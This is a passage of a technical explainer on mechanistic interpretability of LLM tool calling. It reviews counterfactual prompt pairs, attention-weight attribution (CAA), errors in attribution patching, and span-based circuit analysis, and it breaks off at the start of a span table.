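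The researchers also counted how often the probability of the tool-call token fell by more than 5% of its original value, because rates can hide changes on individual prompts. With substitution, this happened in 70% to 77% of samples for the three smaller Qwen3 models and in more than 90% for the other two models. In about a quarter of samples for the smaller models, replacing a parameter made little difference or made a call more likely.

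Qwen3-8B still calls the wrong tool on 23.2% of the prompts with a substituted parameter, compared with 0.04% for random tools. Some of these errors may come from the shared topic, and some from the parameters that still fit, because tools in $D_1$ have between two and five parameters and the intervention changes only one. The formal definition treats a tool with one ill-fitting parameter out of five as misaligned, but the models evidently respond to the degree of alignment. Testing a tool on the same topic with no fitting parameters would help to separate the two explanations.

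The larger table also shows no steady effect of model size. Qwen3-8B has the lowest rate on the original prompts and Qwen3-32B the highest, with the 4B and 14B models almost equal in between. Four models from one family can't establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect the bias to disappear in larger models.

### Keeping only the pairs whose decision flips

Liu and colleagues filter the pairs by the model's behaviour before looking inside it. To study how the model checks relevance, they keep prompts on which it refuses the irrelevant tool but makes a call when given the right one. To study how it matches details to parameters, they keep prompts on which it wrongly calls the tool but refuses after a substitution. They draw 500 pairs of each type from a part of $D_1$ set aside for this purpose.

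The filter excludes pairs with no change of decision to explain, such as those where the model calls both the Nintendo tool and the PlayStation tool. Including many such pairs would dilute the contrast, but selecting pairs by their outcome also affects what the analysis can find.

The filter excludes errors that persist after the substitution. Qwen3-8B makes a wrong call on 53.4% of the $D_1$ prompts and still does so on 23.2% after substitution. If every prompt that fails after substitution also failed before it, the filter discards 43% of the wrong calls. For Watt-Tool, the same calculation gives 17%. In the remaining pairs, one parameter decided whether the model made the wrong call, and many of these were probably close decisions to begin with. A mechanism found in these pairs may not explain the errors that persist, and a comparison between two models uses sets of prompts that were filtered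 to different degrees.

The filter also makes the decision differ between the two sides of every pair. Suppose a head only prepares the format of a tool call after earlier layers have determined that the model will make one. The head would be active on one side and inactive on the other, so the contrast would select it even though it reads no information about relevance or fit. Only a test on pairs where the factor changes but the decision doesn't could rule this out.

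Finally, the two types of contrast come from different prompts. A model either refuses the Nintendo tool or calls it, so the store example can be used to study relevance or fit, but not both. If the prompts a model gets right also differ from those it gets wrong in some other way, such as by covering more common topics, the two competing pathways that Liu and colleagues later describe could partly reflect that difference.

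Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, use the same kind of filter on pairs that differ far less. In each prompt, the model has a file-writing tool and a programming task. The two versions of a prompt differ only in one verb. For example, one begins "Save the function body in solve.py" and the other "Explore the function body in solve.py". They use five verbs that ask for an action, such as "write" and "build", and five that ask for a discussion, such as "review" and "study". For each of seven models, they keep 500 pairs in which the action verb leads to a tool call and the discussion verb leads to plain text. They acknowledge that their account of how the decision forms may not apply to prompts built in other ways, and they test part of it on requests that contain none of these verbs.

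Researchers who filter this way can at least report how many pairs they dropped and repeat the final test on the unfiltered set. A result that holds on both sets is much less likely to be caused by the filtering.

### Similar wording as a rival explanation

A tool whose parameters fit the query also tends to resemble it in meaning. For example, `region` is closer to "Canadian" than `include_dlc` is. Models might therefore call a tool because its description resembles the query, rather than because its parameters fit. Liu and colleagues tested this by making the two explanations predict opposite results.

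They moved parameters out of the slots and into the tool's description, filling in the user's values. For the query about hiking shoes for males who overpronate, the altered sandals tool recommends "male sandals" and takes only a foot condition. The description now repeats a word from the query, which should raise its similarity to the query, but the model has one fewer slot to fill.

They measured similarity by using a separate model to turn each text into a vector, then computing the cosine of the angle between the tool and query vectors. On $D_4$, moving four parameters raised the average similarity from 52.3 to 63.1 on a scale where identical directions score 100. Over the same steps, the tool invocation rate of Qwen3-8B fell from 83.1% to 57.1% and that of Watt-Tool from 40.0% to 24.9%. The other models also made fewer calls, although ToolACE's rate fell by only 8 points and rose slightly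 at one of the steps.

Overall similarity therefore can't be what drives the wrong calls. The test doesn't rule out some influence from wording, because the number of slots fell while the similarity rose, and the loss of slots may have outweighed a smaller opposite effect. The similarity score also covers the tool's whole text, so it could miss the effect of a single matching word in the tool's name.

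### Reasoning before the call

Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before answering. This reasoning might help a model notice that the Nintendo store doesn't sell PlayStation games. Liu and colleagues compared the models with and without thinking mode on 250 prompts from $D_1$, built from 10 templates with five pairings per template and five queries per pairing.

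Thinking lowered the tool invocation rate from 47.2% to 30.8% in Qwen3-8B and from 50.8% to 29.2% in Qwen3-14B. With thinking on, substituting a parameter roughly halved these rates, to 15.6% and 14.0%, which is close to the proportional drop without thinking. Reasoning thus seems to make wrong calls rarer without removing the models' sensitivity to how well the parameters fit. The sample is small and covers only ten templates, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

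Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) found the opposite effect in *The Reasoning Trap*. They gave models queries that required a particular tool and offered them an unrelated one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. Turning thinking on raised the error rate of Qwen3-8B from 36.2% to 56.8% and that of Qwen3-32B from 46.6% to 50.7%.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. Yin and colleagues had a language model judge the full responses, and they counted both misusing the available tool and inventing a more suitable one as errors. The tool invocation rate measures only whether a model opens a call. A model that reasons at length might be better at rejecting the Nintendo tool but also more likely to invent a PlayStation tool. The tools and queries also differ, so we can conclude only that thinking mode doesn't reliably prevent errors when the available tools are irrelevant.

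### A checklist of confounds

SABEval controls for more than random pairing does, but its counterfactuals still change several things besides the intended factor. Pairs built for other tasks may have the same problem.

- Do the two versions differ in length? Removal shortens the tool definition and addition lengthens it, yet both lower the tool invocation rate, so the length of the definition can't explain the whole effect. The steps from $D_0$ to $D_4$ are less well controlled because they lengthen the query as well. Length can matter in its own right. Gong and colleagues compared neutral requests, such as "Handle the function body", with requests for a discussion. With the full prompt, the probabilities of a tool call differed by 0.845, and without the tool definition by 0.541. Replacing the definition with other text of the same length gave a difference between these two values, which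 suggests that the definition's length contributed as well as its content. Filler of this kind is a useful control whenever one version is longer.

- Does the change alter which words the tool and the query share? SABEval's queries must contain the exact name of the class, so the right tool has "playstation" in its name and the query says "PlayStation", while the wrong tool lacks the word. A model could pass the relevance check by matching words, without representing what the tool does. Moving parameters into the description doesn't test this, because it leaves the class names alone. Queries that identify the platform indirectly, for example by mentioning a PS5, would make word matching less useful.

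- Does one changed word stand for one changed factor? Replacing "save" with "explore" changes what the user wants, but it also replaces a common programming command with a vaguer word. Using several verbs on each side reduces the risk that a result depends on one of them, provided that they occur about equally often. In the 300 pairs that Gong and colleagues used to analyse Qwen3-8B, "study" appears 76 times and "inspect" only 6.

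- Does the change give the model a second good reason to refuse? All parameters in SABEval are required, so a tool with an empty `include_dlc` slot lacks information that it needs. Even if the tool were the right one, the model should ask the user for the missing value. A drop in calls after addition or substitution may therefore reflect a sensible check for missing values. Removal avoids this problem, and it still halves the rate for Qwen3-8B. Making the same substitution in the PlayStation tool would show how much of the effect has nothing to do with irrelevance, but none of the four counterfactuals combines a relevant tool with parameters that don't fit.

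- Does a change to one factor affect the other? Without `region`, the Nintendo tool can no longer check a particular country's store, so it is even less useful to someone asking about Canada. By the formal definition it was irrelevant all along, but a model may treat relevance as a matter of degree. Supplying the right tool has side effects too. The word "Nintendo" appears in the tool's name, in its description and in the description of the `region` parameter, so the swap also changes text inside the part that is supposed to stay fixed.

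## Scoring each attention weight

CAA first scores every attention weight in a single prompt by how much the model's decision depends on it. Liu and colleagues define the importance of the weight $\alpha^h_{i,j}$ in head $h$ as the drop in a metric $m$ when they set the weight to zero:

$$I(m, \alpha^h_{i,j}, x) = m(x) - m\big(x \mid do(\alpha^h_{i,j} = 0)\big)$$

The $do$ notation marks an intervention on the model rather than a change of input. Suppose a head at the last token of the store prompt reads from "switch". If zeroing that attention weight lowers the metric from 0.69 to 0.40, the weight has an importance of 0.29. A negative importance means the weight was lowering the metric.

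### From exact effect to estimate

Since measuring this exactly takes one run per weight, CAA uses the estimate from attribution patching. This estimate treats $m$ as a function of a single weight and replaces the function with its tangent at the weight's actual value. Following the tangent back to zero gives $m(0) \approx m(\alpha) - \alpha\, m'(\alpha)$, and substituting this into the definition leaves

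$$I \approx \alpha^h_{i,j} \cdot \frac{\partial m(x)}{\partial \alpha^h_{i,j}}$$

One forward and one backward pass are enough to score all the attention weights in the prompt, but the software has to keep the full attention matrices in memory. The fastest attention implementations never store them, so researchers usually have to switch to a slower one.

The chain rule shows what the estimate measures. A weight affects the model only through the vector it adds to the residual stream at the target position, so

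$$\alpha_{i,j}\, \frac{\partial m}{\partial \alpha_{i,j}} = \Big(\frac{\partial m}{\partial h(x)_i}\Big)^{\!\top} \big(\alpha_{i,j}\, W_O v_j\big)$$

The first factor is the direction in which a small change to the head's output would raise the metric fastest. The second is token $j$'s contribution to that output. A large attention weight therefore gets a low score if the token's value vector is short or carries irrelevant information.

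The formula is older than CAA. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, trace the first-order expansion to papers from 2016 and 2017 and to Nanda's attribution patching. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) multiplied each head's output by its gradient to decide which heads to prune. Hao and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to single attention weights in self-attention attribution, but averaged the gradient along a path from zero attention to the actual weights. Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, used the plain product of weight and gradient to study how models learn from examples in a prompt. They found that information collects at the examples' labels before it reaches the final position. The 2019 and 2023 papers both used absolute values, whereas CAA keeps the sign because it must separate the weights that favour a call from those that oppose it.

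### The other weights stay as they are

Liu and colleagues zero a weight after the softmax, so the head's other weights keep their values and the total falls below 1. The alternative is to block the token before the softmax by setting its attention score (the number the softmax converts into a weight) to minus infinity. The remaining weights then grow so that they add up to 1.

The choice between zeroing a weight and blocking its score matters most for attention sinks. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on the first token of the prompt and spreads the other 0.1 over the tool definition. Zeroing the 0.9 removes only what the first token contributed, which is often very little. Blocking the first token's score multiplies the weights on the tool definition by ten, so the output changes much more from the added attention to the tool definition than from the loss of the first token.

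Blocking a score can also hide a token that matters. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, describe a head with weights of 0.5 on each of two tokens whose values are both 1. Blocking either token moves all the attention to the other, and the output stays at 1. They call this attention self-repair. It affects gradients too. If $a_j$ is the score of token $j$, $s_j$ its weight, and $g_j$ the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, then

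$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\, (g_j - g_k)$$

Two tokens with the same content have the same $g$, so the terms cancel and the gradient on the score is zero, even though the head depends on the pair. The gradient on the weight is $g_j$, which doesn't cancel. Zeroing one weight after the softmax lowers the output from 1 to 0.5, so each token gets half the credit. Scoring the weight is therefore useful for tool definitions, which are repetitive. A head that reads every mention of "Nintendo" would look unimportant if researchers blocked the mentions one at a time before the softmax.

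The intervention has the usual drawback of zero ablation because it makes the attention weights add up to less than 1, which never happens in ordinary use. The score shows how much the decision depends on what the head took from a token. It doesn't predict what the model would do if the head couldn't attend to that token at all.

### A tool call against the best refusal

Liu and colleagues use two metrics, each the negative of the other. With $\mathcal{R}$ for a set of tokens that can begin a refusal, they are

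$$m_{\text{str}}(x) = \log P(w_{\text{tool}} \mid x) - \max_{w \in \mathcal{R}} \log P(w \mid x), \qquad m_{\text{sem}}(x) = -\,m_{\text{str}}(x)$$

They use $m_{\text{str}}$ to look for links that match details to parameters and promote a call, and $m_{\text{sem}}$ to look for links that check relevance and promote a refusal. Switching metrics on a given prompt only flips the sign of every score, but CAA needs both because a later step discards negative scores.

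Subtracting two log-probabilities keeps the gradients usable when the model is confident. If the tool-call token has a probability $P$ of 0.999, the gradient of $P$ with respect to the token's own logit is $P(1-P)$, or about 0.001, and the gradient of $\log P$ is $1-P$, which is also 0.001. Either way, every score in the prompt is scaled by this factor, so a link that is essential to the decision can score close to zero. The difference between the two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits, because the softmax denominators cancel. Its gradient is 1 for the tool-call logit and −1 for the refusal logit, however confident the model is. Without the subtraction, prompts on which the model is confident would contribute almost nothing to an average over prompts.

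Liu and colleagues chose the refusal tokens by looking at how each model begins its refusals. They used "The", "I", "None" and "It" for the Qwen3 models, and only "The" and "I" for ToolACE and Watt-Tool. These tokens cover more than 98% of refusals. The tool-call token is a special token in Qwen3 but an ordinary opening square bracket in the other two models, which write calls as a bracketed list of functions.

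Anyone who applies the method to a new model has to repeat this step. These words are not used only in refusals. A model that invents an answer might begin "The game is on sale", and the metric would count this as a refusal. Strictly speaking, then, the metric compares calling a tool with replying in text.

Taking the maximum over refusal tokens also introduces a small error. The gradient uses only the refusal token that is most likely in the unmodified run. If zeroing a weight makes "It" more likely than "I", the exact metric switches to "It", but the estimate still uses "I". As a result, the estimate is a little too low for $m_{\text{str}}$ and a little too high for $m_{\text{sem}}$.

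### An example with two tokens

Suppose a head reads from two tokens with weights 0.6 and 0.4, and their values are the single numbers 2 and −1. The head's output is $0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 1 = 0.8$. Let the rest of the network be tanh, an S-shaped curve that flattens out near 1 and −1, so the metric is $\tanh(0.8) = 0.664$. Without the first weight, the output is −0.4 and the metric is −0.380. The exact importance of the first weight is therefore $0.664 + 0.380 = 1.044$.

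The estimate uses the slope of tanh at 0.8, which is $1 - 0.664^2 = 0.559$. Multiplying this slope by the value 2 gives a gradient of 1.118 with respect to the weight, and multiplying that gradient by 0.6 gives an estimate of 0.671. This is 36% too low because tanh is flatter at 0.8 than over most of the range between 0.8 and −0.4.

A second-order estimate also takes the curvature into account:

$$I \approx \alpha\, m'(\alpha) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha^2\, m''(\alpha)$$

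The second derivative is −2.970, so the extra term adds 0.535 and the estimate rises to 1.205. This is 15% too high, because the formula assumes that the curvature at 0.8 stays the same along the whole path, whereas tanh straightens out near zero and then bends the other way. Splitting the path into smaller steps and recalculating the slope and curvature at each one improves the estimate, to 1.114 with two steps and 1.057 with five.

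The errors don't all go in the same direction. For the second weight, the exact importance is −0.170 and the first-order estimate is −0.224, which is too large in magnitude. The exact effects differ in magnitude by a factor of six, but the estimates differ only by a factor of three.

Saturation makes the estimate much worse. If the first value is 10 instead of 2, the head's output is 5.6, where tanh is almost flat. The exact importance is 1.380, while the first-order estimate is 0.0003 and the second-order estimate is 0.002. Ranking weights by either estimate would discard the weight that determines the output.

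### The error comes from the rest of the network

In the example, the head's output is linear in the weight, and all the curvature comes from tanh. In a real transformer, a head's output is also linear in each attention weight, because the weight multiplies a fixed value vector. Any error in CAA's estimate must therefore arise after the head, in normalisation, MLPs and the attention of later layers.

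Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that downstream effects also dominate for components whose own response is curved. They studied attribution patching on the outputs of heads and on MLP neurons. If the patch changes an activation by $\delta$, the error of the first-order estimate is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric, called the Hessian, and $\Phi$ is a remainder that shrinks with the cube of the patch. An obvious shortcut is to compute the curvature of the neuron's own activation function and ignore the rest of the network. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as this local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). Correcting the estimates with the local value produced errors above 750%, which is worse than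 no correction.

For an attention weight, $\delta$ is $-\alpha$. The quadratic term grows with $\alpha^2$ and the estimate with $\alpha$, so as long as the remainder is small, the relative error is roughly proportional to the weight. Estimates for the many small weights in a prompt should therefore be good. Estimates are least reliable for heads that put most of their attention on one informative token, which are often the heads researchers most want to find.

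To flag unreliable estimates, Zhang and Wang divide the quadratic term by the first-order estimate $\hat\Delta$:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

A score near 0 means the estimate is probably accurate, and a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. The first weight in the example scores 0.80 in the ordinary case and 6.0 in the saturated one. On Pythia-410M, the researchers used a threshold of 0.3 to find estimates that were off by more than 50%. This caught 89% of those estimates, but only 36% of the flagged components had such an error. The score worked much better once the researchers excluded the quarter of components with the smallest patches or the smallest true effects.

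The score is more useful for deciding which estimates need several steps or an exact measurement than for deciding which ones get the simple correction. Zhang and Wang propose correcting only the flagged components to save computation, but the score already contains the correction term, so anyone who has computed the score can apply the simple correction with no extra computation.

### What the correction achieves

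The correction adds $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$ to the first-order estimate. Zhang and Wang compute the Hessian-vector product $H\delta$ by differentiating the gradient along $\delta$. This takes one more backward pass and avoids building the full Hessian, which would be enormous. On Pythia-410M, it raised the time per prompt from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds. A multi-step version splits the patch into equal parts and recomputes the gradient and the curvature at each one.

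The researchers tested 14 combinations of model and task, using models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For each combination, they took the five heads with the largest true effects and divided the average error on these heads by the range of true effects. The table gives this error as a percentage for six combinations. Integrated gradients, the main competing method, averages the gradient at ten points along the path from the original activation to the patched one. GIM is the method of Edin and colleagues.

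| Model and task | First-order estimate | One correction step | Five steps | Integrated gradients | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual completion | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run | 30.6 |
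| Llama-3.1-8B, factual completion | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run | 71.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual completion | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run | 89.5 |

A single step lowered the error in 13 of the 14 combinations. The exception was indirect object identification in Pythia-410M, where the patch was so large that the correction overshot and more than doubled the error. Five steps brought the error below its uncorrected level. In the larger models, integrated gradients would have taken about 25 days of GPU time per task, while the single-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 hours.

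The results are worse for factual completion, where most of the error remains even after five steps. This is odd because integrated gradients should converge on the exact effect as the number of points grows. Either the metric changes too abruptly along the path for ten points to capture, or the estimates and the exact measurements describe slightly different interventions. On indirect object identification in Pythia-410M, going from 10 to 35 points did not lower the error (17.3% and 18.5%), which suggests the second explanation. Until someone determines which explanation is right, the large errors on factual completion are weak evidence about curvature.

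The errors in the table also come from the five heads with the largest effects. For a typical head, the first-order estimate had a median error of only 4% to 7% in four smaller models, and one correction step reduced it to about 1%. In GPT-2 small, the first-order ranking included 19 of the top 20 heads for indirect object identification, and the corrected ranking included all 20. The missing head detects repeated names. Its true effect was 0.765, the seventh largest of 144, but the first-order estimate was 0.174, which ranked it 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404, which moved the head up to 12th.

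The accuracy of the estimates also depends on what replaces the original value. Setting whole heads to zero, the intervention closest to CAA's, gave median errors between 9% and 19%, which the correction reduced by 50% to 88%. In GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the median error was 13.2% with zeros but 4.9% with activations from another prompt. A zero is often further from the original value than another prompt's activation is, so the estimate has to extrapolate further along the tangent.

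The choice of metric mattered less. For 128 neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, the first-order error was 38.9% with a logit difference and 40.9% with a log-probability, a gap well within the measurement uncertainty. This shows that removing the final softmax leaves most of the nonlinearity in place. The logit difference may still be useful, because its main benefit comes when the model is almost certain of its answer.

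Zhang and Wang didn't test single attention weights, and their method would be hard to apply to millions of them. The correction for one weight needs that weight's curvature, $\partial^2 m / \partial \alpha^2$. A single Hessian-vector product for all weights gives each weight's curvature plus its interactions with every other weight, which play no part when only one weight is zeroed. Separating the two exactly takes one product per weight, which is as impractical as exact ablation for all the weights but feasible for a short list of candidates. Statistical methods can approximate the individual curvatures from a limited number of random products.

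### AtP\* and GIM

Two earlier methods address specific causes of error but not the general curvature. Kramár and colleagues developed AtP\* after finding two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components.

The first is saturated attention. When a head's weight on a token is close to 0 or 1, a small change to the query or key barely moves it, so the gradient is close to zero even if a full patch would redirect the head. AtP\* recomputes the softmax with the patched query or key and multiplies the resulting change in the attention weights by the gradient on those weights:

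$$\hat I = \sum_k \big(\alpha_k^{\text{patched}} - \alpha_k\big)\, \frac{\partial m}{\partial \alpha_k}$$

If the patch set a single weight to zero, this would be CAA's estimate with the sign reversed. CAA therefore already avoids the problem in the head it scores, but the gradient still passes through the softmaxes of later layers, where saturation can distort it.

The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a head raises the metric by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the estimate overstates the indirect part by 10%, the total comes out as 0.01 and the head disappears from the ranking. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. This method would have to be adapted for CAA, because taking absolute values removes the difference between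 promoting and opposing a call.

Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) targets self-repair. In the backward pass, it recomputes each softmax at a higher temperature, which evens out the attention weights and prevents the gradients of redundant tokens from cancelling. It also holds the scaling factors of the normalisation layers fixed, since these layers amplify the remaining components when one is removed. It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. In Edin and colleagues' example, a query of 12 and a key of 15 both depend on an input of 3. Setting the input to zero lowers their product by 180, but the ordinary gradient gives an estimate of 360 because it includes the input's effect through the query and again through the key.

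How well GIM performs seems to depend on what it is used for. Edin and colleagues report the best results so far on the circuit localisation track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests whether the selected connections together reproduce the behaviour. On the heads with the largest effects, Zhang and Wang found GIM significantly worse than the plain first-order estimate in 12 of 13 comparisons. In a smaller comparison on Pythia-410M that covered heads in general, GIM and AtP\* both did better than the plain estimate, with errors of 2.6% and 2.9% against 4.4%. Zhang and Wang's own correction had an error of 1.0%.

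These results are consistent with each other if GIM estimates the effect of changing many components at once, as its designers intended. CAA defines importance as the effect of zeroing one weight alone, so a method that estimates joint effects would be less accurate by that definition. GIM might still better identify which links to change together, so researchers who plan to amplify or suppress a whole pathway could compare the two rankings.

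### Errors that survive averaging

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) shows that the errors of attribution patching are partly systematic. On a single prompt, many components' errors share the same sign, and across prompts of one task, the same components tend to be wrong in the same direction. In an example on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. CAA averages its scores over hundreds of prompts, which would mostly cancel random errors but not systematic ones.

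This regularity also makes the errors correctable. The researchers measured some effects exactly on a set of calibration prompts and used each component's average error to adjust its estimates on new prompts. They tested this on the attention heads of two models, including Qwen3-8B, which Liu and colleagues also study. On factual completion, the adjustment reduced the error of the average effects by 75% to 79%. Estimating the averages from the exact measurements alone was 6 to 15 times worse, because a few prompts are enough to estimate a component's typical error much better than its typical effect. They project that the adjustment would save more computation than calibration uses within a few thousand prompts. CAA scores 2,000 prompts, so the adjustment would save little computation there, but the exact measurements would show how large the errors are.

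CAA subtracts one group's scores from the other's, so systematic errors would do little harm if they were equal on the originals and the counterfactuals. But the errors can differ, because the model refuses on one side and calls the tool on the other, and the curvature may not be the same in both states. In the two-token example, if the second token has a value of −3 instead of −1 in the counterfactual, the head's output is 0 and falls to −1.2 without the first token. The exact importance of the first weight is then 0.834, lower than its 1.044 on the original, but the first-order estimate is 1.200, higher than the 0.671 on the original. The estimates therefore place the weight on the counterfactual side of the contrast, when it belongs on the original side according to the exact scores.

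Liu and colleagues report no comparison of their estimates with exact ablation of single links, so nobody knows how often something like this happens in the tool-calling prompts. They do set groups of the top-ranked links to zero and measure the effect. This is a good test of whether the selected links matter, but it can't reveal links that the estimate missed.

Researchers could check the scores directly by measuring the exact effect of zeroing each of 200 links on 50 prompts from every group. They would take the 100 highest-ranked links and draw another 100 at random from the rest, with small, medium and large estimates equally represented. With two contrasts and two sides to each, this would take 40,000 forward passes, compared with tens of millions to test every weight on a single prompt. The results for the top links would show whether the scores have roughly the right size and sign,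 and those for the random links would show how much the ranking leaves out. Kramár and colleagues suggest a similar check for attribution patching. After verifying the highest-ranked components, they patch random subsets of the rest to put a statistical limit on the effects they may have missed.

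## Grouping tokens into spans and contrasting the groups

A prompt of 300 tokens gives Qwen3-8B about 52 million attention weights, and CAA's first step assigns a score to each of them. If the next prompt has 280 tokens, the two sets of scores cannot be averaged weight by weight. CAA therefore adds up the scores within labelled spans, such as the tool definition and the user query, and compares the totals for the original prompts with those for the counterfactuals. Liu and colleagues took summing by span from Haklay and colleagues, who developed it to find circuits in prompts of varying length.

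### The errors of ignoring position

Haklay and colleagues show that the simpler method of adding up each connection's scores over the whole prompt causes two kinds of error. The first is cancellation, as when a connection that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another totals 0 and ranks below connections that total 4 and 2. The second is overestimation. A connection that scores 1.5 at each of two positions totals 3, so it ranks above one that scores 2 at the first position and 0 at the second, even though the lower-ranked connection has the larger effect at the first position.

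They measured both errors on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Their reference ranking summed the absolute scores over all positions and examples. To measure cancellation, they compared it with a ranking that summed the signed scores within each example before taking absolute values. To measure overestimation, they compared it with one that kept only the largest absolute score in each example. As a control, they applied the same method to different subsets of the data. The table shows the percentage of top-ranked connections that differed.

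| Connections compared | Cancellation | Control | Overestimation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1 | 3.9 | 17.5 | 3.6 |
| Top 5% | 13.4 | 2.4 | 14.6 | 2.1 |
| Top 10% | 12.1 | 2.3 | 12.4 | 2.2 |

For the top 1% of connections, changing how positions are combined has more than four times the effect of changing the data. The differences are largest among the highest-ranked connections, which are the ones researchers usually interpret.

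These figures don't establish which ranking is right. If researchers plan to remove a connection at every position at once, effects of 100 and −100 may cancel in practice, and many small effects may add up to a large one. But a total over the whole prompt doesn't show where a connection acts, and it can be near zero even when the connection has an effect at individual positions.

### Schemas and the abstract graph

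Haklay and colleagues' solution is a schema, an ordered list of labelled spans that together cover every prompt in a dataset. For example, "war" in "The war lasted from 1453 to 14" might be labelled "Subject". "Black Plague" would have the same label in another sentence, even though it has more tokens.

The method first scores every connection between components in an example, using the example's own tokens. It then adds up the scores of all connections that run between the same components and the same two spans. The totals belong to an abstract graph, which has the same components as the model but only one position per span. Finally, the method averages the totals over the $N$ examples in the dataset:

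$$G(c) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{u \in T_n(c)} g_n(u)$$

Here $c$ is a connection in the abstract graph, $T_n(c)$ is the set of token-level connections it stands for in example $n$, and $g_n(u)$ is the score of a connection $u$ in that set. The model never runs on the abstract graph, so to test a circuit on a prompt, the researchers translate each selected connection into all the token-level connections it stands for and ablate the rest.

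A schema requires the same spans in the same order in every example. Information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a connection from span 2 to span 4 can't exist in a prompt where span 4 comes first. This is a problem even for indirect object identification, because some sentences begin "When Mary and John" and others "When John and Mary", with John as the subject in both. Haklay and colleagues split the sentences into two datasets with separate schemas. Putting both names into one span would have avoided the split but mixed their signals. Splitting also fits the finding by Franco and colleagues that GPT-2 small identifies the correct name in different ways in the two kinds of sentence.

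Tool-calling prompts easily satisfy the order condition because the model's chat template, the fixed text around the variable parts, always puts the tool definition and the user query in the same places.

### Query, key and value edges

Standard edge attribution patching covers only connections between components at the same position. Haklay and colleagues developed position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP) to also capture how information moves between positions. PEAP adds edges that run from a source position $j$ to a later target position $t$ through an attention head.

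There are three such edges because the head uses three vectors: the query $q_t$ at the target, and the key $k_j$ and value $v_j$ at each source. With $d$ for the length of the query and key vectors, the attention weights are

$$\alpha_{t,j} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_t^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

With $z_t$ for the head's original output, PEAP calculates a changed output $z_t^*$ for each edge:

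- For the value edge, it replaces $v_j$ with its value from the counterfactual run and leaves the attention weights alone. This measures the effect of the content that the head takes from $j$.
- For the key edge, it replaces $k_j$ and recalculates the softmax, so the head's attention to every token can change.
- For the query edge, it replaces $q_t$ only in the comparison with $k_j$ and again recalculates the softmax.

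The score is the change in the head's output multiplied by the gradient of the metric $M$ with respect to that output:

$$g = (z_t^* - z_t)^\top\, \nabla_{z_t} M$$

PEAP calculates the change inside the head exactly, including the softmax, and approximates only the downstream effect. Scoring all these edges separately produces large graphs. For one of the two kinds of name sentence, the average prompt has about 593,000 edges in GPT-2 small and 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B.

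CAA's score for the attention weight $\alpha_{t,j}$ equals PEAP's value-edge score when $v_j$ is replaced with zero for target $t$, but with the opposite sign. Setting the weight to zero and replacing the value with zero both remove $\alpha_{t,j} W_O v_j$ from the head's output, but PEAP subtracts the original metric from the changed one and CAA does the reverse. CAA has no equivalent of the query and key edges, so it can show that a head moves important content from the tool definition to the query, but not what made the head attend to the tool definition.

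Unlike CAA, PEAP also needs values to patch in, which a schema doesn't supply. For the name sentences, Haklay and colleagues used counterfactuals with the same structure but different names. To test for gender bias in pronouns, they replaced activations with averages over 16 examples, because different counterfactuals would have isolated different parts of the mechanism.

### Having a language model write the schema

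Deciding where spans begin and end in a dataset without a fixed template takes knowledge of both the task and the model, so Haklay and colleagues tried to automate it. They gave a language model three groups of five examples and asked for a schema for each group. They then gave it all fifteen examples together and had it merge the three schemas into one. If it couldn't apply the merged schema to at least 80% of the examples, the process started again.

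A schema based on the text alone may miss distinctions that matter inside the model under study. The researchers therefore calculated how sensitive the output was to each token. With $e_t$ for the vector that represents the token at position $t$ when it enters the model, the score is

$$s(t) = \lVert e_t \cdot \nabla_{e_t} M \rVert$$

They converted the scores into shares with a softmax and marked each token whose share was above $1/n$ in a prompt of $n$ tokens. If tokens in a particular role were marked in many examples, the language model had to put each token in that role in its own span.

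The marks made a clear difference on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where the model should complete the second year with a number above 41. The language model put all four digits of the first year into one span without the marks, but separated "17" from "41" with them, as the human-written schema did. Small circuits based on this schema reproduced the model's behaviour better.

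Claude 3.5 Sonnet applied its schemas validly to 92% to 100% of the examples, meaning that every token belonged to exactly one continuous span and the spans were in the right order. On average, its labels matched a human's for 82% to 100% of the spans. These results come from the best of three runs for each task, and in one of the other runs only 48% of the examples were valid. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o didn't reach the required standard. Newer models may be more reliable, but a validity check can't detect a label that is in the right order but on the wrong words.

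### The twelve spans of a tool-calling prompt

Liu and colleagues didn't need a language model to find the boundaries because the chat template already supplies them. They divided each Qwen3 prompt into twelve spans:

| Span | Content |
|---|---|
| System start | The marker that opens the system message |
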